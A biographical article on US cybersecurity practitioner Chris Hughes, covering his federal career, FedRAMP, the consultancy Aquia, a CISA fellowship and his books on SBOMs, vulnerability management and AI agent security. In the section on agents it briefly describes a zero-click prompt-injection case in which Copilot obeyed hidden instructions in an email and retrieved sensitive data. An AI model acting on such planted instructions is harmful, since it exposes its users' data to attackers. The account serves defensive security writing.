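# Chris Hughes: a career from federal cybersecurity to Resilient Cyber and AI security

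## Air Force, Navy and FedRAMP: the early career in his own account

Chris Hughes is an American cybersecurity practitioner and writer, not to be confused with the Chris Hughes who co-founded Facebook. He served in the US Air Force and worked as a civilian for the Navy and for the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's property and purchasing. In 2021 he co-founded the consultancy Aquia. He also runs Resilient Cyber, a newsletter and podcast. He says its weekly readers include more than 30,000 security professionals, and the Cloud Security Alliance biography *Chris Hughes* gives the figure as "tens of thousands". Neither number comes from an outside count. The biography also lists a seat on a review board at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, and a book on securing AI agents, which are systems in which an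 AI model uses tools and takes actions. In January 2026 he joined Zenity, a company that sells security for such agents. He approaches AI security as a practitioner, not as an AI researcher.

Most of the public record of his early career comes from Hughes himself, in interviews and in short biographies.

### From the help desk to the cloud

Hughes gives the fullest account of his early career in NeoSystems' *Cyber Seen & Heard with Chris Hughes of Aquia*, an August 2021 podcast interview hosted by Erin Keating. He was on active duty in the Air Force from 2008 to 2012 and arrived with no formal training in IT or security. The Air Force sent him through its technical school and then put him to work. In a later interview, The Application Security Podcast's *Chris Hughes -- Software Transparency*, he said he started on the help desk, then moved to network and system administration, and then to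 security, which fascinated him. He remembered running cable and stacking servers.

In those four years he earned perhaps one certification. He had more reason to study after leaving the service, because he had no guaranteed pay and no degree, and the GI Bill (the federal education benefit for veterans) was effectively a source of income. He took a bachelor's in IT systems with a focus on networking, then an MBA for the business side, then a master's in cybersecurity because he felt he needed to get more technical again. IANS's *Chris Hughes*, a biography from a firm that lists him on its faculty, dates the MBA from Strayer University to March 2015, the master's from Dakota State University to August 2018, and a certificate for chief information security officers from Carnegie Mellon University to June 2021. He also started a doctorate and put it on hold.

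By 2021 he estimated that he held at least 20 certifications. He told Keating that an exam date gives him a fixed period to concentrate on one topic, and that choosing which exams to take lets him follow what employers want. He dislikes the industry's habit of treating certifications and experience as opposites, since a job may never expose someone to the technology they need to learn. But in a Forcepoint interview dated 9 February in Metacast's *Cloud Is Great* (2021), he said that even with his Amazon and Microsoft certifications, he felt he knew almost nothing about the two companies' cloud services. Amazon alone had more than 200, and they kept changing.

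Hughes came to specialize in cloud security partly by accident. As a Navy civilian, he was working with the Defense Health Agency, whose leadership had ordered a move to the cloud. He was the project's information system security manager, in effect its lead security officer, and he knew nothing about cloud computing. He does not like being responsible for things he does not understand, so he studied Amazon's platform and then others. He also saw that organizations everywhere were moving to the cloud and treating security as an afterthought, which made cloud security a sensible career choice.

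Hughes's lesson from government service was largely about staff. He told Forcepoint's hosts that at both the Navy and GSA he saw agencies struggle with slow hiring, pay below private-sector levels, and employees close to retirement who had not kept up with the technology. He therefore advised organizations moving to the cloud to begin with a training plan for the people who would configure it and with published benchmarks for secure settings.

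### FedRAMP and the case for outside assessment

FedRAMP is the government programme that assesses and authorizes cloud services for federal use. A company that wants to sell such a service to agencies first puts in place a set of security controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a specific requirement, such as limiting who may hold an administrator's account. An independent firm, called a "third-party assessment organization", then tests the controls by hand and with automated tools, scans for known flaws and tries to break in. FedRAMP guidance calls for an "independent and honest assessment" of the system's overall risk and a list of any controls the firm did not test because the service inherits them from another provider. Officials use the findings to decide whether to authorize the service, and they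 may authorize it with some problems still open if the company has a plan to fix them. The company then has to keep showing that the controls still work, a process called continuous monitoring.

The people who make that decision have changed since Hughes worked there. In his time, a company could seek authorization from a single agency or provisional authorization from the Joint Authorization Board, whose members were the chief information officers of GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The board's job, under its FedRAMP charter, was to set a government-wide baseline. A new FedRAMP Board took over in May 2024, according to GSA's *FedRAMP board launched to support safe, secure use of cloud services* (2024). That August, FedRAMP (2024) described its move to a single type of authorization. Under that move, the old board's monitoring work would pass at first to its three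 member agencies or to FedRAMP itself. FedRAMP has since been testing a larger overhaul, "20x", in successive pilots.

Hughes argues for outside assessment because a supplier that vouches for its own security needs the revenue, and so is inclined to say yes. His evidence was the defence industry, where contractors used to declare that they met NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government data, and nobody checked. Then, he told Keating, it became "very apparent that no one had really done it". He cited no audit, and "no one" is surely too strong, but his point about incentives does not depend on that claim. The Defense Department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which, like FedRAMP, brings in an independent assessor.

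Hughes said in the Forcepoint interview that compliance frameworks can delay getting new technology to the people who need it. He welcomed the idea of CMMC and FedRAMP recognizing each other's results but doubted it would be simple, because FedRAMP allowed open findings and CMMC, at the time, did not.

By 2024 Hughes was giving more weight to the cost and delay of outside review than he had in 2021. *Building Resilient Software* is an ITSPmagazine interview from the aftermath of that year's CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. The government had by then begun to require software suppliers to attest to their own development practices, and Hughes repeated his doubts about taking their word. He also noted that FedRAMP, after more than a decade, had authorized only about 350 services in a market with tens of thousands of vendors.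 The comparison is loose, since many of those vendors have no interest in federal customers. He blamed the bottleneck of third-party review, which he called costly, cumbersome and slow. He now presented self-attestation and outside review as two flawed options, and he left open who would be qualified to judge a supplier, against what standard and how often.

### What stays with the customer

Under the shared responsibility model, the provider of an authorized cloud service handles some security controls and the customer handles the rest. The split depends on the product. A customer that rents bare computing power has to secure most of the software running on it, while a customer that buys a finished application has much less to do. Providers set out the split in a document called a customer responsibility matrix. The arrangement appeals to small businesses because they inherit a large body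 of security work that they could not afford to do alone. But Hughes thinks most companies do not understand what they still have to do themselves.

Suppose a small contractor keeps its client files in an online document service and dismisses an employee on a Friday. The provider has to guard the data centre, patch the servers and login software, and give customers a way to close accounts, but the contractor has to close the employee's account. If nobody does, the former employee can log in on Monday with a valid password and download every file, even though the provider's controls all worked and an assessor who tested them would have found nothing wrong. Keating brought up the dismissed employee in the NeoSystems interview. Hughes agreed, and added that in almost every version of the model, the customer keeps at least some control over its users and remains accountable for its data.

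Citing the research firm Gartner, he said that the overwhelming majority of cloud breaches come from customers' own misconfiguration. When Forcepoint's hosts asked what one thing he would fix in commercial cloud security, he chose customers' understanding of this model rather than anything technical. But he acknowledged that some services had been open to the whole internet by default, and he wanted providers to ship safer settings. Amazon had started to do so with its S3 storage service after a run of public data exposures for which it was partly to blame.

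### The post at GSA

Hughes has said little about his own part in FedRAMP. On The Application Security Podcast, he described working with GSA and reviewing cloud services on their way to the federal marketplace. The only detailed description is in *Chris H*, a copy of his LinkedIn profile on the recruitment site Stackforce. It lists him at GSA from April to September 2020 as a cloud security engineer at GS-15, the top grade of the general civil-service pay scale, and as GSA's technical representative to the Joint Authorization Board. It also lists him as security manager for cloud systems in GSA's Technology Transformation Services. According to the personal reference site wilsonmar, the board's three member agencies designated technical representatives to support their chief information officers, so Hughes would have worked for the board but not sat on it.

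The closest dated support is the speaker list for NeoSystems' *Cloud Security Town Hall*, a March 2021 webinar, which billed him as "Former GSA JAB". It links him to the board within months of his supposed departure but doesn't confirm his title or how long he stayed. He was speaking of GSA in the past tense by February 2021. The exact months come only from the copied profile. Later biographies vary in how much importance they give the job. Aquia's *Chris Hughes* describes him as a former civil servant in GSA's FedRAMP programme, which fits the other evidence. Cloud Wars' *Chris Hughes* credits him with "leadership roles within FedRAMP", a stronger claim than five months as a technical representative would support.

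### Dates that do not agree

Hughes worked for several private companies between his government posts. The copied profile is again the main source, but other sources confirm parts of it. Forcepoint introduced him as a managing consultant at Oteemo, and his SC Media contributor page, *Chris Hughes*, still lists his title from Rise8, his last employer before Aquia.

| Dates in the copied profile | Employer | Support elsewhere |
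|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to January 2012 | US Air Force | Hughes gave the same years to NeoSystems |
| March 2012 to December 2014 | Prosoft, then ISC Consulting Group | None; Hughes recalled being at the Navy |
| December 2014 to March 2019 | Navy (SPAWAR, its information systems command) | Hughes recalled roughly 2012 to 2016 |
| August 2019 to April 2020 | Kinect Consulting | None |
| April to September 2020 | GSA | Employer and FedRAMP work, but not the months |
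| September 2020 to March 2021 | Oteemo | Forcepoint, February 2021 |
| April to June 2021 | Rise8 | Job title only, from SC Media |

The largest conflict concerns the Navy. When Keating asked how long he was there, Hughes said "about four and a half years", then that he did not remember, and settled on 2012 to 2016 or so. The profile's Navy entries run to four years and three months, which is close to his estimate, but they start on a different date. The profile also lists him as a cloud information system security manager, the role he described on the Defense Health Agency project, from July 2016 to December 2018, mostly after he remembered leaving. The most likely explanation is a slip of memory in a live interview, though it would take a Navy employment record to settle the matter.

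The figures for his total experience are harder to reconcile. In February 2021, thirteen years after he joined the Air Force, Forcepoint's host credited him with more than 15 years in the field, while the biography on the same page said "nearly 15". The programme of DevSecOps Days Pittsburgh (2022) said "nearly 20 years", though a count from 2008 gives 14. His Cloud Security Alliance profile, current in late 2026, says "over 20", though the same count gives 18. Work before the Air Force does not explain the gap, because in the newsletter's own description, which Newsletterly's *Chris Hughes* reproduces, he counts "over 20 years" starting with his Air Force service. Generous rounding could account for some of these figures and an earlier enlistment for all of them, but no available record shows which explanation is correct.

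### Teaching

Hughes also taught graduate students while holding these jobs. The copied profile lists him as an adjunct professor in the master's programme in cybersecurity at University of Maryland Global Campus (UMGC) from October 2016. If that is right, he began almost two years before he finished his own master's in the subject, though he already had the MBA. The profile lists courses on cybersecurity foundations, attack prevention and digital forensics, and a capstone. UMGC's *Cyberspace and Cybersecurity Foundations* describes the foundations course as a six-credit course that ranges from security architecture to business continuity planning and includes laboratory work. He also taught cloud networking, architecture and security at Capitol Technology University, until January 2022 according to the profile. Aquia's biography, which dates from after his second book, still lists the Capitol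 job as current, but the company may not have updated that line.

Hughes told Forcepoint's hosts that foundational courses should teach principles that outlast any particular technology, and that advanced courses should prepare students for the tools employers use now. He admitted to Keating that his reasons for teaching were partly selfish. He does not consider himself much of a public speaker, so he makes sure he knows a subject before he explains it to an audience. He also remembered having fewer cheap courses and podcasts to learn from when he started, and wanted to help people at that stage. When Keating said it was unusual for competitors to share so much, Hughes answered with a friend's maxim that information is free but clients pay for execution.

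## Aquia and the CISA fellowship: what company and agency documents show

When Hughes quoted that maxim, the company he had co-founded was six months old and still needed to find clients. He, David Maskeroni and John Sasser founded Aquia on 4 February 2021, according to Aquia's *Our Story*. Sasser had spent years at commercial technology companies like Apple and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Maskeroni, an Army veteran, had spent six years at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the government's largest health insurance programmes, and later worked for the contractors Nuna and TISTA, according to GovConWire's *Aquia Brings Back Co-Founder David Maskeroni as CEO*. Hughes had a background in federal security and seems to have started the company on the side while working for Oteemo and then Rise8.

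Aquia mostly provides engineers and compliance specialists who help agencies build software in the cloud and get it approved for use. At first it worked under other contractors. Its list of press releases begins in December 2021 with a subcontract at CMS, and work for the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense followed. In 2023 the firm added packaged services, including one for companies seeking FedRAMP authorization. In August 2024, Maskeroni said Aquia had nearly 60 employees and had grown by an average of about 215% a year. Both figures are the company's, and he did not specify whether the growth was in revenue or staff.

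Aquia is also a "service-disabled veteran-owned small business", a federal category for small firms owned and controlled by veterans with service-connected disabilities. The Department of Veterans Affairs verified its status in July 2022. Agencies can reserve contracts for firms in this category and can sometimes award one without competition. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) marked a software purchase, *Automation and Orchestration Platform* (2024), as a sole-source award of this kind. The status lets a firm compete against fewer others, but it is not evidence that the firm does good work.

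### What an authorization to operate is

Much of Aquia's business concerns the authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's signed decision that an agency may use an information system despite the remaining security risk. CMS's *Authorization to Operate (ATO)* describes a process that resembles a FedRAMP review but covers an agency's own system. The team responsible for the system first rates how much harm a breach could do, and the rating determines which NIST controls apply. Building, documenting and testing the controls takes months, and the team generally has to renew the authorization every three years or after a major change. An agency still has to authorize the systems it builds on a FedRAMP-approved cloud service.

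Critics think the process takes too much effort for the security it provides. *Outpaced* (2026), a study mainly of military software by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that assessors rarely have enough expertise in all four of the areas they need: the software, the threats, the mission and the rules. It calls the result "compliance theater". One proposed remedy is continuous authorization, or cATO, in which automated tools test each change to a system and keep the evidence up to date. Officials can then follow the system's condition from day to day instead of relying on a review that may be two years old.

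### The CMS platform and the 74% figure

In January 2022 Aquia joined the contractor RevaComm's team on a five-year contract for batCAVE, a shared platform where CMS's software teams could build and run applications. According to the company press release *Veteran-Owned Startup Awarded Multi-Year Federal Task Order for Cybersecurity* (PRLog, 2022), Aquia would engineer the platform's security, run a "purple team" that both attacked and defended the platform, and automate compliance work.

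A shared platform saves work because applications inherit its controls. If the platform already records who logs in and protects those records from tampering, the team behind a new benefits website does not have to build that function or describe it from scratch. GovCIO Media's *CMS CISO Outlines Goals to Enable Innovation, Security* identifies CMS's security chief as Wood, who wanted to build such functions once and "maximize control inheritance", leaving teams free to work on features.

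Aquia's *Building a Platform-as-a-Service in AWS* reports results for an unnamed federal agency that is very probably CMS. The client holds health data on millions of Americans, and Aquia did the same kinds of work at CMS. The platform's security plan passed its evaluation with no findings, and *Breaking the Federal ATO Bottleneck*, a post by Yawn, Aquia's director of compliance engineering, reports a zero-finding assessment at CMS.

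Aquia mapped the platform to 352 controls and calculated that applications could inherit 74% of them, which would leave an application team with roughly 90 to handle itself. It also reported a 74% reduction in "compliance overhead" for the applications' security plans. Authorization time fell from nine months to six, a reduction Aquia rounds to 30%, and the time needed to join the platform fell from two or three months to less than one.

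Aquia later attached the 74% to the wrong measure. In a press release about its authorization product, cATO+, Aquia (2025) again claimed 74% less compliance overhead, but in the release's standard company description it said it had "reduced authorization timelines by 74%". A cut of that size would turn nine months into about ten weeks, not six months. Yawn and the case study both list the 74% and the 30% separately, so the claim about time looks like an editing mistake.

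Yawn also claims that approval time fell from between six and 18 months to six weeks, and the 2025 release gives a figure of "as little as two weeks". Later projects may have been faster, but neither text includes the data behind these figures. The case study does not explain how Aquia measured overhead or how many applications it counted. None of these figures shows whether the applications became harder to attack.

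### The patent office contract

USPTO hired Aquia on 24 September 2024 to set up a continuous authorization programme. SAM Daily's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Services* (2024), a copy of the office's official notice, gives a total of $15,140,124.80. That sum includes four optional one-year extensions after the first year, so the contract matches Aquia's description of a "5-year, $15-million contract" only if the office uses every option. The office agreed to pay by the hour because it considered the work too unpredictable for a fixed price.

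Two firms bid, according to *Aquia scores $15M USPTO Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Services contract*, a report from the contracting news site OrangeSlices. The office had reserved the contract for small businesses in general, so Aquia did not need its veteran-owned status to compete. Aquia called this its first prime contract, meaning one held directly with the client, in an announcement that the site reproduced as *Aquia Inc. Wins 5-Year $15-Million USPTO Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Contract*.

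Eight months after the award, Aquia announced that it had "successfully implemented" cATO+ at the office. USPTO's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the SCS-SaaS-RegScale (RegScale)* (2026) describes a commercial compliance tool that supports both traditional authorizations and the office's continuous authorization effort. So in August 2026, almost two years into the work, the office was still pursuing continuous authorization but had not fully replaced the old process. Aquia's work may still have been useful, but the assessment does not measure what the contract achieved.

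### From security chief to chief executive

Hughes was Aquia's chief information security officer (CISO) in May 2023 and next became its president. OrangeSlices' *SDVOSB and Elev8 GovCon Honoree Aquia names Chris Hughes as President* quotes his undated post about the job, which lists business development, partnerships, growth, strategy and "industry engagement". The change moved him further towards selling the company's work and representing it in public.

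On 22 August 2024, Aquia named Hughes president and chief executive, with responsibility for day-to-day operations (Aquia, 2024). Maskeroni, who had been chief executive since the founding, became chief revenue officer. The promotion can hardly explain the patent office contract that came a month later, because the office had first publicized the requirement in February, according to OrangeSlices.

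Hughes was Aquia's chief executive for a little over a year. In October 2025 he wrote in the Resilient Cyber newsletter that he had just taken part in Aquia's 2026 sales kickoff "with my team". In January 2026 he announced there that he had joined Zenity, but Resilient Cyber (2026) included no statement from him about leaving Aquia. GovConWire reported that Hughes was stepping down as chief executive "after over a year of service" and that Maskeroni was returning to the post.

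GovConWire's report is undated but probably appeared between November 2025 and the following spring. It mentions a contract that an Aquia joint venture won "in November" and another from April, and Aquia's own list dates the disability claims contract, apparently the April one, to 2025. The Zenity announcement falls within that period, and a handover around the turn of the year is consistent with the available evidence. Maskeroni thanked Hughes for strengthening client relationships and acting as a "brand advocate". He gave no reason for the change, and it is unclear from the report whether Hughes kept a stake in the company.

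### The terms of the CISA fellowship

While at Aquia, Hughes worked part-time for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of US civilian federal networks. CISA launched its Cyber Innovation Fellows initiative on 7 June 2022 to bring private-sector specialists into its technical teams (CISA, 2022). It planned for a first group of up to eight fellows to start that autumn.

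According to CISA's *Cyber Innovation Fellows Initiative*, applicants needed several years' experience in a field such as cloud security, AI or secure software development. They had to pass the basic suitability check for federal jobs but did not need a security clearance. Fellows would serve one or two days a week for up to four months, remotely if they preferred. Their employers would keep paying them, and CISA would pay nothing. Fellows could extend their stay but could not serve more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

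CISA did not announce its first fellows, Hughes and Michelle Hook, head of cyberthreat intelligence at CLS International Bank, until May 2023. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Names Chris Hughes, Michelle Hook as Cyber Innovation Fellows* reported that the agency expected more to join in the following months.

Hughes joined CISA's cybersecurity division as a specialist in cloud and application security. The agency wanted him to help develop automated tests, design security into the software supply chain (the outside code, tools and suppliers that software depends on) and assess some of its other capabilities. Later biographies usually describe this work only as software supply chain security.

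Aquia (2023) described the fellows as working with CISA's teams "several days a week", while CISA's director, Jen Easterly, had spoken of "a few days each month". The published terms, which specify one or two days a week, are a better guide. Over four months, that comes to 17 to 35 working days, which is enough to advise on a project or finish a small one but not much time to change a federal agency.

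The date Hughes left the fellowship is unclear. A standard term that began in May 2023 would have ended around September. But his SC Media biography calls him a current fellow, and it also lists him as Aquia's president and credits him with two books, the second published in 2024. He may have extended his stay, or he may have been slow to update the biography. The 130-day limit does not settle the question, because someone who works two days a week all year serves only 104 days. Zenity's later profile of him refers to the fellowship in the past tense.

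Hughes's appointment and its terms are well documented, but there is little record of his influence. The announcements describe what CISA wanted him to do, but neither they nor the later biographies name any guidance, software or policy that he produced. CISA was already working on software supply chain security when he arrived, so its later work on the subject is not evidence of his contribution. He may have given the agency useful advice that never became public.

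### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Such exchanges could ease the hiring problems that Hughes saw at the Navy and GSA. An agency that cannot match private salaries can borrow a specialist for a few weeks while the specialist's employer, such as a contractor or bank, keeps paying them. CISA intended to place fellows where its teams lacked their expertise, and it expected them to return to their employers with a better understanding of how the government responds to attacks. It also wanted to build a community of experts who would keep working with the agency after their fellowships ended (CISA, 2022).

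But the same arrangement places someone inside the government while a company with an interest in its decisions pays their salary. Aquia sold security services to federal agencies. The Org, a site that collects professional profiles, lists the fellowship beside advisory posts at Endor Labs and other security startups, but does not establish that they all overlapped. A fellow who helps CISA decide which automated tests agencies should run on their software, while advising a company that sells one of those tests, could favour that kind of test in good faith because they know it best. There is no evidence that Hughes did so.

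CISA told employers that a fellowship would bring them no "direct benefit or special status". It also barred appointments made in anticipation of a permanent job there, and either side could end a placement early. These rules address favours from CISA more than bias in a fellow's judgment. Federal criminal law may have offered stronger protection, because it bars "special government employees" from taking part in certain matters that affect their own or their employer's finances. The federal definition of these temporary officials has the same 130-day limit as the fellowship. CISA's published terms do not use that label, so whether the law applied to Hughes depends on the form of his appointment.

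A company can also gain from the title alone. Aquia publicized the appointment in a press release, and the Decipher Security Podcast introduced Hughes as both Aquia's co-founder and a CISA fellow. Contracts would be a more serious benefit, and the evidence about them is mildly reassuring. Aquia announced several Defense Department projects in the summer of 2023, soon after his selection, but CISA does not award that department's contracts. Aquia's list of announcements through 2025 includes no contract with CISA. The list would not show less visible advantages, such as early knowledge of what agencies would soon expect from their suppliers.

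## Books, newsletter and podcast: the published work

Hughes's fellowship produced little written work, but he has published a lot elsewhere. His three books, each with a different co-author, total nearly 1,000 pages. He has also hosted a podcast since 2021 and written a weekly newsletter since 2024.

### An ingredients list for software

Wiley published *Software Transparency*, by Hughes and Tony Turner, in June 2023. Turner had worked on software supply chain products at Fortress Information Security before founding Opswright, which makes security engineering software for critical infrastructure. The book covers the risks of relying on outside code and suppliers. An attacker who gets into one widely used component can reach thousands of organizations at once. The main cases are SolarWinds, whose updates carried a hidden back door to its customers; Log4j, a free logging component with a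 severe flaw; and Kaseya, whose management tool criminals used to spread ransomware. In a chapter-by-chapter preview on Resilient Cyber, also titled *Software Transparency*, Hughes wrote that such attacks had risen 742% in three years, citing Sonatype, which sells tools for preventing them.

Hughes and Turner want buyers to be able to see what is in the software they run. Hughes wrote in the preview that suppliers are in the best position to fix problems, but customers often bear the harm. The 12 chapters also cover vulnerability databases, cloud services, industrial control systems and guidance from governments and companies, with separate advice for suppliers and customers.

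The main tool is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. A typical entry has the component's name, version, supplier and a unique identifier, and the list shows which components depend on which. Most suppliers use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP.

Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs, makes the case for them in the book's foreword. He writes that organizations struggled to find the Log4j flaw, disclosed in December 2021, because it was buried deep inside other products, though it was not the hardest flaw to patch.

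Suppose a hospital runs 400 software products and has an SBOM for each. Researchers announce a flaw in certain versions of a logging component. The security team searches all 400 lists for those versions and finds 23 matches. In nine of the matching products, the maker never chose the logging component, but included other software that contained it. Without the lists, the team would have to scan every system or write to the suppliers and wait for replies.

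A matching product may not be open to attack, because it may never run the faulty code. Suppliers can explain this in a companion document called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). If they clear 15 of the hospital's 23 products, the hospital has eight left to check.

The search leaves those eight as vulnerable as before, which is the usual objection to SBOMs. Somebody still has to write and install a patch, or block the attack in some other way. Friedman concedes the point, joking that the "SB" does not stand for "silver bullet". Hughes and Turner also discuss the worry that attackers could read the lists, companies' fears for their intellectual property, and the shortage of tools for using SBOMs. One section is titled "Do I Really Need an SBOM?" An incomplete or outdated list can also give false comfort.

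The experts who helped with the book were hardly neutral. Besides Friedman, they included the technical editor, Steve Springett, who chaired the group behind CycloneDX. The book also expresses some faith that the government can change the market through its power as a buyer, but the basis for that faith has since weakened. In June 2025, Resilient Cyber reported that a new executive order had rolled back the related requirement for suppliers to attest to their development practices.

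### Ranking flaws when there are too many to fix

Hughes and Nikki Robinson's *Effective Vulnerability Management* (2024), also from Wiley, covers what happens after an organization finds its flaws. Robinson has two doctorates, and she wrote her first dissertation on how to score vulnerabilities and how attackers combine them. The book treats patching as one part of a larger job that starts with knowing which systems an organization owns. Later chapters cover secure settings, scoring, threat intelligence and the people who do the work, including their fatigue from constant alerts and decisions.

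Most organizations start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attacker could do. Scores of 9 and above count as critical. But the base score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether a particular organization is exposed to it.

In an illustrative backlog of 500 flaws, CVSS rates 120 as critical. Attackers are already exploiting eight of the 500, of which three are critical and five have lower scores. The team can fix 50 flaws a month. If it works through the critical flaws first, in no particular order, it will fix an average of 1.25 exploited flaws in the first month and won't reach the five with lower scores until the third. If it starts with the exploited flaws, it can fix all eight in the first week and 42 others by the end of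 the month.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) can help the team choose those 42 flaws. EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. If the 42 flaws with the highest estimates average 10%, attackers will probably exploit about four of them within the month. If the team picked 42 flaws that averaged 1%, the expected number would be less than one. These estimates cover exploitation anywhere, because EPSS has no information about the team's own network. EPSS also lacks comprehensive coverage, as SC Media reported.

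Hughes and Robinson also devote a chapter to chaining, in which an attacker combines several flaws. One flaw might let an outsider read a password file, and another might let any logged-in user become an administrator. Each could get a moderate score, yet together they give the attacker control of the whole system. A team that ranks flaws one at a time can easily miss the combined risk.

Sasha Romanosky, a RAND researcher who helped create CVSS, defended it to CyberScoop, saying that it captures the properties of vulnerabilities "in a systematic way". Other experts told the publication that defenders still need a quick measure of severity. The example above is consistent with this, because the mistake there was to use severity to decide what to fix first. CVSS also has optional measures for current threats and local conditions, but somebody has to fill them in for each flaw. Daniel Stenberg,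 who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, objects more fundamentally in *CVSS is dead to us* to giving one score to a flaw in software that people use in many different ways.

Choosing what to fix first gets harder as the number of known flaws grows. In January 2026, Resilient Cyber put the number of flaws newly catalogued in 2025 at more than 48,000. That June, Hughes used a projection of 66,000 in a headline.

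Independent assessments of the two Wiley books are few and short. getAbstract, which summarizes books, gives the second, *Effective Vulnerability Management*, a rating of 9 and praises its concrete examples. Nucleus Security, which sells vulnerability management software, offers selected chapters of the same book with its own commentary. This is a marketing edition, so its praise for the authors carries little weight.

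### "The death of CVSS as federal policy"

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which changed how federal civilian agencies decide which flaws to fix first. It replaced two older directives. According to *BOD 26-04*, a post by the security company GuidePoint Security, the first gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical under CVSS on internet-facing systems, and 30 days to fix those rated high. The second set deadlines for every flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used.

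ExecutiveGov reported that agencies now have to consider four things together: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. For the most dangerous combinations, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must look for signs that somebody has already broken in. Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* lists the other deadlines as 14 days, 60 days and the next system upgrade.

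Two days after the directive came out, Hughes published an essay, "The Death of CVSS As Federal Policy". In the subtitle, he welcomed the end of "CVSS Compliance Theater" and the arrival of "Actual Risk Management". Security Boulevard's *CVSS Is Officially Dead* (2026) also used the phrase from his title, crediting it only to a "veteran practitioner", presumably Hughes.

The phrase is accurate in the narrow sense that civilian agencies no longer have to set their deadlines by CVSS. But for more than four years the KEV catalogue had already been a second basis for deadlines, and agencies can still use CVSS as background information.

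The directive also addresses a complaint Hughes had made about the KEV rules. In a 2025 issue of the Resilient Cyber newsletter, he discussed a report by the vendor Ox Security, which found that many exploited flaws pose little danger to particular organizations. Hughes wrote that the federal practice of patching everything in the catalogue by a deadline ignored this, and he called compliance a "blunt instrument". Under the directive, agencies no longer have to treat an exploited flaw on a machine that outsiders cannot reach the same way as one on a public website.

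The strictest of the new rules, a three-day deadline, will be hard to meet. The law firm Wiley (unrelated to the publisher) called it "extremely aggressive" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* and noted that it assumes a fix already exists. GuidePoint worried that agencies and their inspectors general might turn the directive back into a checklist, which would make Hughes's celebration look premature. FedRAMP (2026) has already extended the change beyond the agencies, giving the cloud services it oversees until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules.

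Hughes still sees a use for scores. In June 2025 he announced that he was a founding member of an OWASP project to develop a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. An essay in July 2026 was about whether jailbreaks, ways of getting an AI model to ignore its safety rules, need their own CVSS.

### *Securing AI Agents*

Springer published Hughes's third book, *Securing AI Agents: Foundations, Frameworks, and Real-World Deployment*, on 2 October 2025. Some of his biographies call it "Securing Agentic AI". Hughes wrote it with Ken Huang, the first-named author, for security professionals, AI developers and researchers (Huang and Hughes, 2025). The two had also worked together on a Cloud Security Alliance paper about identity for AI agents.

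An agent can act on what it reads, which gives attackers a new way into a system. In June 2025, Hughes's newsletter described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant by the security company Aim Security. An attacker emailed a user hidden instructions, and Copilot followed them when it scanned the mailbox, retrieving sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The problem gets worse with several agents. If one agent reads email and another controls a customer database, the second needs a way to check who is behind a request from the first and what that person may see.

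*Securing AI Agents*, by Huang and Hughes, covers how to map likely attacks on a system of agents, how to secure the agents' identities and communications, and how to test them. It draws on frameworks from the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP, two organizations in which Hughes has been active. According to a bookseller's description, it also includes case studies of startups that sell agent security. These are useful to buyers of such products, but they need careful reading because Hughes advised security startups and joined a company in this market three months after the book came out.

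In *Securing AI Agents*, a review on his Substack, Bob Gourley of OODA, a firm that advises executives on technology risk, called the book "incredible" and "exactly what the world needs right now". He thought it gave people on the front lines the practical detail that his own firm's guidance for executives and boards left out. Gourley offers an outside opinion, but his review is more an enthusiastic recommendation than a critical test of the book's advice.

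### The podcast

Hughes and Robinson were discussing vulnerability scoring three years before their book came out. They released the first episode of the Resilient Cyber podcast on 28 February 2021, less than a month after Hughes co-founded Aquia. In the 23-minute *Introductions, Vulnerability Chaining & Human Factors Research* (2021), they introduced themselves and discussed Robinson's doctoral research. They said they wanted to keep learning and to bring in experts from the field's many specialties.

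The early guests came mostly from the federal field Hughes worked in. In April and May 2021, Hughes posted episodes on the authorization process, military cloud computing, the Army's software factory, and psychology and security. Each host was also the featured speaker in an episode. The hosts divided up interview questions in advance, and a list on My Podcast Data marks each one "Chris" or "Nikki". In one interview, Hughes asked a fellow veteran how military service had shaped the guest's career in the industry, and Robinson asked about the move from practitioner to chief executive.

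Robinson's departure as co-host is harder to date. *Software Transparency* still described Hughes as a co-host in 2023, but later listings name only him. Podstatus' *Resilient Cyber* (2025) counted 182 episodes by September of that year, about three a month since the show began. The show was still running in March 2026, when Audible's *Resilient Cyber* listed an interview with Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, about protecting small businesses.

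### The newsletter

The weekly newsletter grew out of Hughes's habit of sharing articles on LinkedIn, where he had more than 60,000 followers by mid-2024. According to the first issue, people kept asking whether he saved those links anywhere. He had already been using the Resilient Cyber name for articles and podcasts, and would now also send out a weekly selection of links on security leadership, AI and software security, with his comments.

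Hughes built *Resilient Cyber* on Substack, a newsletter platform. SideStack lists it as having more than 30,000 free subscribers and paid plans from $5 a month. Its main site now runs on beehiiv, a rival platform, and its archive goes back to the 2021 podcasts. He may still be publishing on both, since Newsletterly lists the Substack edition as active. Issue 100 appeared on 4 June 2026, almost two years after the first.

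Hughes also writes longer essays, and published about two dozen between 9 May and 24 August 2026. Most take around ten minutes to read, and many explain a new report, standard or government decision.

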